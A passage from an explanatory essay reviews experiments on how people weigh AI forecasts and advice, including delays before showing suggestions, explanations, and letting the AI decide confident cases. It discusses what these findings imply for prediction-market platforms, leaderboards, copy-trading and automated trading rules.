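Hiding forecasts helped the Estimize crowd but not the individuals in it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the same kind of delay can help individuals catch an AI's mistakes. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers programmed it to pick the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

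Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others faced one of three obstacles. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The three obstacles had similar effects, so the table combines them. It covers the choice of which ingredient to remove:

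| | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% |

The first row is calculated from the other published results. The obstacles improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions grew from 8 to 19 percentage points. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected a few more of the AI's good suggestions, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

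Obstacles would improve people's overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, assuming people reacted to it in the same way. If it was wrong only 10% of the time, the obstacles would lower accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points. Both groups with the AI did much better than people without it, who chose correctly 42% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that the obstacles mostly helped those who enjoy it. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles raised the share who still picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others, a similar improvement. The groups differed more on the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. Only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly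 on it.

Participants found the system more complicated with the obstacles, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A trading app that added a 30-second wait might lose customers to one that didn't.

A market's price is always visible, but an app could ask for a probability before it shows the agent's forecast. The metro reader would type 45%, see the agent's 75%, and then have to explain a 30-point difference instead of moving towards the agent's number without noticing. The app would also have a record of the reader's own forecasts, which is the only way to find out how much weight they deserve. However, typing a number first may make people more stubborn. Berger and colleagues found that people who judged a case and then saw an AI disagree changed their minds too rarely.

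### What the screen shows about the agent

A list of the agent's inputs is probably the most useful thing to display. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, such a list cut participants' prediction error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm weighed those inputs. They could tell from the list what the algorithm had left out, which helped them judge when and in which direction to depart from its prediction.

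The same list leads people to follow the algorithm on one question and overrule it on the next, so they get better at judging when to rely on it rather than trusting it more or less overall. An equivalent for the metro agent might be a short list of sources with their dates, such as an inspection report from 3 June, the operator's press release from 28 May and the contract's settlement rules. A reader who knows about a strike vote on 5 June could see at once that the agent has missed it.

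However, an agent's reading list is harder to interpret than a list of variables in a demand forecast. A language model may open forty articles and base its forecast on two, so an article's presence on the list doesn't show that it influenced the forecast. The absence of a topic is more informative. If no article on the list is about the strike vote, the agent probably doesn't know about it, although an article on another subject might have mentioned it in passing.

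The wording of the question users answer matters too. Instead of "What is your forecast?", a site could ask "What do you know that isn't on this list, and how far should it move the forecast?" *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends this second question, which makes the person's answer an input to the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it, which suggests that users would like this arrangement, though the question might also lead them to make something up.

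#### The agent's record

Publishing an agent's accuracy helps people choose between agents. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) gave people advice from algorithms, human experts or systems that combine the two, and varied whether they stated the source's accuracy. Stating it made people use advice from all three types of source more, and the more accurate the source, the more they used its advice. When accuracy wasn't stated, people expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more than advice from the other sources.

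People respond to an agent's stated track record in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount. The students in Tse and colleagues' study relied too much on a bad algorithm even after reading its average error, apparently because they had nothing to compare that error with. An agent's profile should therefore show its score beside the market's and the user's, along with the number of questions the score is based on and the date the developer last changed the model.

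Even a complete and accurate track record doesn't show which of an agent's forecasts are bad. If the metro agent beats the market slightly on average, the reader still has to work out whether it will do so on this question.

#### Explanations

In experiments, explanations have helped with this less than one might expect, given that they let a reader check the reasoning behind each forecast. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people managed alone. Every group with an AI saw its answer and how confident it was, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer, and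 for logic questions it was a written argument.

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, their accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and average accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% with explanations.

The explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes there were mostly obvious, and Bansal and colleagues think people stopped trusting its arguments after noticing a few.

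To fix the problem, the researchers tested a version that also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was less confident than usual. People became less likely to follow the AI in these cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. On the beer reviews, people who saw two-sided explanations written by a human expert were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, though more of them found the assistant useful (70% compared with 57%).

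The experiments suggest that it is risky to judge a forecasting agent by its rationale. Fluent paragraphs about safety inspections may persuade the metro reader to accept 75% without helping them tell whether 75% is right. Rationales may still help in forecasting, because people reading a beer review already have all the evidence in front of them, while a forecasting rationale can contain a fact the reader didn't know. That fact can improve the forecast even if the rationale's argument is poor. An app could therefore show the facts and their sources first, including the strongest fact against the forecast, and show the argument only to readers who ask for it.

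Confidence displays would also need rethinking. The beer AI's confidence was the probability that its answer was correct, which the researchers had adjusted to match its actual accuracy. A forecasting agent's 75% is already such a probability, so users might reasonably wonder what a "high confidence" label next to it meant. Tiwari and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence did not help predict when they would beat an existing forecast.

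### Who makes the final forecast

A platform can also let the AI decide some questions alone, so that people don't have to weigh its advice on them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) returned to this idea in a much larger test than the radiologist experiment, with which it shares two authors. The researchers asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers converted its raw answers into calibrated probabilities.

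In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for each of 30 statements and then gave their own. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone, at 73.3%. These averages conceal a pattern. If the AI gives a statement a probability of *x*, someone who just follows it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with how often people were actually right after seeing *x*:

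| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if they follow the AI | Right in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved a lot on the AI's forecast when it was unsure, giving a probability between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, where the AI was more confident, they made the forecast worse and would have done better by copying it.

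If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, this curve is enough to predict how well other designs would work, such as making the AI vaguer to keep people alert. Suppose the AI gives 24% for half of the statements and 81% for the other half. People who see those numbers are right about 76% of the time on average. If the platform showed them only the average of about 53%, they would be right roughly 63% of the time. Because the curve is U-shaped, people are always more accurate on average when they see the exact number.

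The researchers used the curve to choose five designs, then tested them on about 2,000 new people:

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | Only as low, middling or high | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
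| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

The best design gave confident cases to the AI and uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the work. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, since a prediction near 50% contains little information. If people had to decide everything, on the other hand, seeing the AI's prediction was worth 3.4 points, and a rough three-level signal did just as well as the exact number. (The low, middling and high signals appeared as 24%, 57% and 81%.)

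Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that asking each person for their own probability and combining it ideally with the AI's would have given 75.3% accuracy, barely better than the best design they tested.

Some of this carries over to forecasting, but the division of labour only works if the AI's confidence is justified. The researchers could check GPT-4o's numbers against about 42,000 statements with known answers, while few forecasting agents have even a few hundred resolved forecasts. In *TimeSeek*, language models did much worse than the market when prices were near $0 or $1, so an agent's 97% forecast isn't necessarily worth following when the price is 80 cents.

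The goal was also different, because the researchers counted only whether each answer was on the right side of 50%. Saying 55% about a true statement was as good as saying 95%, though the two answers would lead to very different Brier scores or trading profits.

A rule that lets the agent decide every case in which it is confident would also stop a reader who has seen that the station has no tracks from correcting the forecast. A platform could adopt the agent's forecast by default and let users overrule it if they name a fact the agent wasn't given. Nobody seems to have tested this design, but Balakrishnan and colleagues' third experiment, in which they steered people to use only their private information when departing from the algorithm, supports it indirectly.

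#### Overconfidence mattered more than distrust

People did worse than the AI on cases where its confidence was high, perhaps because they trusted it too little or themselves too much. Either would make someone stick to a wrong answer, but the two problems need different remedies.

The participants were overconfident: 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. To compare the two explanations, the researchers estimated what people would have believed without the AI's help and how they combined this with its prediction. In a simple version of the model, which resembles the formula for the radiologists, people multiplied the log odds from the AI's evidence by 0.8 and the log odds from their own by 1.6, while the ideal value for both is about 1.

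An example shows what these numbers do. Suppose half of all statements are true, a person's own research supports 70% for one of them, and the AI says 25%:

| Weights | Final probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal (1 on the AI, 1 on own research) | 44% | False |
| Participants' weights (0.8 and 1.6) | 62% | True |
| Correct only the distrust of the AI (1 and 1.6) | 56% | True |
| Correct only the overconfidence (0.8 and 1) | 49% | False |

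Correcting the overconfidence is enough to change the person's answer, while correcting only the distrust leaves it the same. Using a fuller version of the model, the researchers estimated that removing the overconfidence would have raised average accuracy across the experiment by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for removing all the distrust and 2.2 for perfect updating.

If this holds for forecasters, banners that advertise how good an agent is address the wrong problem. Platforms would do better to show users their own calibration, such as "Events you called 90% likely happened 70% of the time." This is an inference that the experiment didn't test. Feedback alone may not be enough, because participants saw the correct answer after every statement and remained overconfident.

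The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. A platform might therefore need to persuade experienced forecasters that an agent is good, and show newcomers that their own forecasts are worse than they think.

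Overconfidence can help a crowd because, as Da and Huang point out, overconfident forecasters put more of their own information into the consensus instead of repeating what others have said. A site that corrected its users' overconfidence could make each of them more accurate but their average less accurate, unless it also collected their forecasts before showing them any others.

#### What changes when the AI improves

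GPT-4o is now old, so Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. In the best design, people would still decide 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5%, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's prediction, they would be right 83% of the time, less often than Sol alone.

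These figures come from calculations, not from a new experiment with people. They assume that people who see "80%" from Sol react just as people did to "80%" from GPT-4o. If people trust newer models more, they would overrule Sol less often and lose less. The task also gives people little information that Sol lacks, such as the sight of an empty station platform, because almost everything needed to check a statement from Wikipedia is online, where Sol can find it too.

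### Separate tournaments and labels for bots

Platforms already use some of these designs, though rarely to improve how people rely on agents. Metaculus keeps a leaderboard for AI models, but a reader who looks up a model there may overestimate an agent that uses it with worse search tools. Metaculus also runs separate bot tournaments, which produce the kind of record users need because the Pros answer some of the same questions.

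On a site where bots and people forecast the same questions, labels could show which accounts are automated. That alone probably wouldn't change much, because in Himmelstein and Budescu's studies, people's preference for human or algorithmic advice had no effect on how far the advice moved them. A label that named the underlying model would be more useful. If eight bots hold YES and six of them run on the same model, those six amount to little more than one opinion.

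### Public positions, leaderboards and copying

Polymarket's public trading records let anyone follow a successful account. Followers may read too much into its positions, because arbitrage, hedging and market making all leave holdings that look like forecasts. A platform could reduce this problem by showing both sides of an account's holdings together, with the price and date of each purchase.

Ranking accounts by profit can also make luck look like skill. Suppose 1,000 agents with no skill each stake everything on ten even bets in a row. On average, about one will win all ten and multiply its money by 1,024. That agent will top the leaderboard, ahead of skilled agents that bet carefully. Ranking agents by accuracy relative to the market price, with a minimum number of resolved questions, would put the lucky agent much lower.

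Social features on a trading platform can change which stocks people trade. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the Canadian province's financial regulator, tested this with more than 3,500 people on a simulated platform. According to OSC's *Gamification Revisited* (2024), a feed of other users' posts led people to trade 12% more in the stocks the experiment promoted. The option to copy the trades of a user the platform described as "high performing" led them to trade 18% more in those stocks, but didn't affect how many trades they made overall.

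The regulator thinks such influence is likely to harm investors, for instance by leaving them with too few different stocks, but the trial measured the influence and not the harm. Copying a good trader could be a sensible way to defer, and it may well work better than picking trades alone for someone with no information of their own.

Copying a good trade in a prediction market can lose money if the price has risen since the agent bought. Suppose the metro agent puts the probability at 64% and buys YES at 60 cents, for an expected profit of 4 cents per contract. Its followers' purchases then push the price up to 67 cents. Anyone who copies the trade at that price loses an average of 3 cents per contract, even if the agent's estimate is exactly right. The agent could also sell to its followers at a profit. A copy button could keep followers from overpaying by showing the agent's probability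 and blocking purchases above it. It is unclear whether any platform does this.

Letting an agent trade from one's own account, as Public's customers can, leads to a different error. Suppose a user writes the rule "buy YES on the metro line whenever it drops below 50 cents" and stops following the news. The drivers then vote to strike, and the price falls to 35 cents. The program still buys, because the rule depends only on the price and not on why it fell. It will tend to buy most when other traders know something that the user doesn't. This is an omission error of the kind Skitka described, except that the user made the forecast and the machine only keeps acting on it.

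An expiry date on each rule would limit the damage, as would a pause after any sudden price move that lasts until the user has looked again. Neither has been tested in this setting. An alert before every trade would be of limited use, because someone who receives thirty a day will probably start approving trades without reading the alerts.

### Whether a platform gains from good judgement

Exchanges like Kalshi charge fees on trades, so they earn more when people trade more. People may not trade more when they rely on agents accurately. The metro reader pays a fee if she disagrees with the agent and buys NO, or defers to it and buys YES. If she moves halfway towards the agent's forecast, she ends up at the market's 60%, has no reason to trade, and pays nothing.

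As people get better at combining their own views with the agent's forecast and the market price, their forecasts will tend to move closer to the price, and they will have less reason to trade. A platform paid per trade therefore has a short-term interest in features that make people feel confident, whether they are following the agent or betting against it.

Platform design can increase how much people trade. In an earlier experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), 2,430 people received $10,000 in play money to trade stocks, and those who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades. Similar features can also help users diversify. In a later experiment, four game-like features each made people's portfolios 3.5% to 4.5% more diversified, according to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator’s study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*.

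Exchanges also have some reasons to want careful users. People who lose money quickly may leave, and a market whose prices are known to be accurate is more useful to hedgers and the press. Without trading data from the exchanges, we can only guess how these interests balance out. Metaculus has no trades to charge for, and Estimize, whose product was the consensus forecast, was willing to make its users' individual forecasts slightly worse to improve the consensus.
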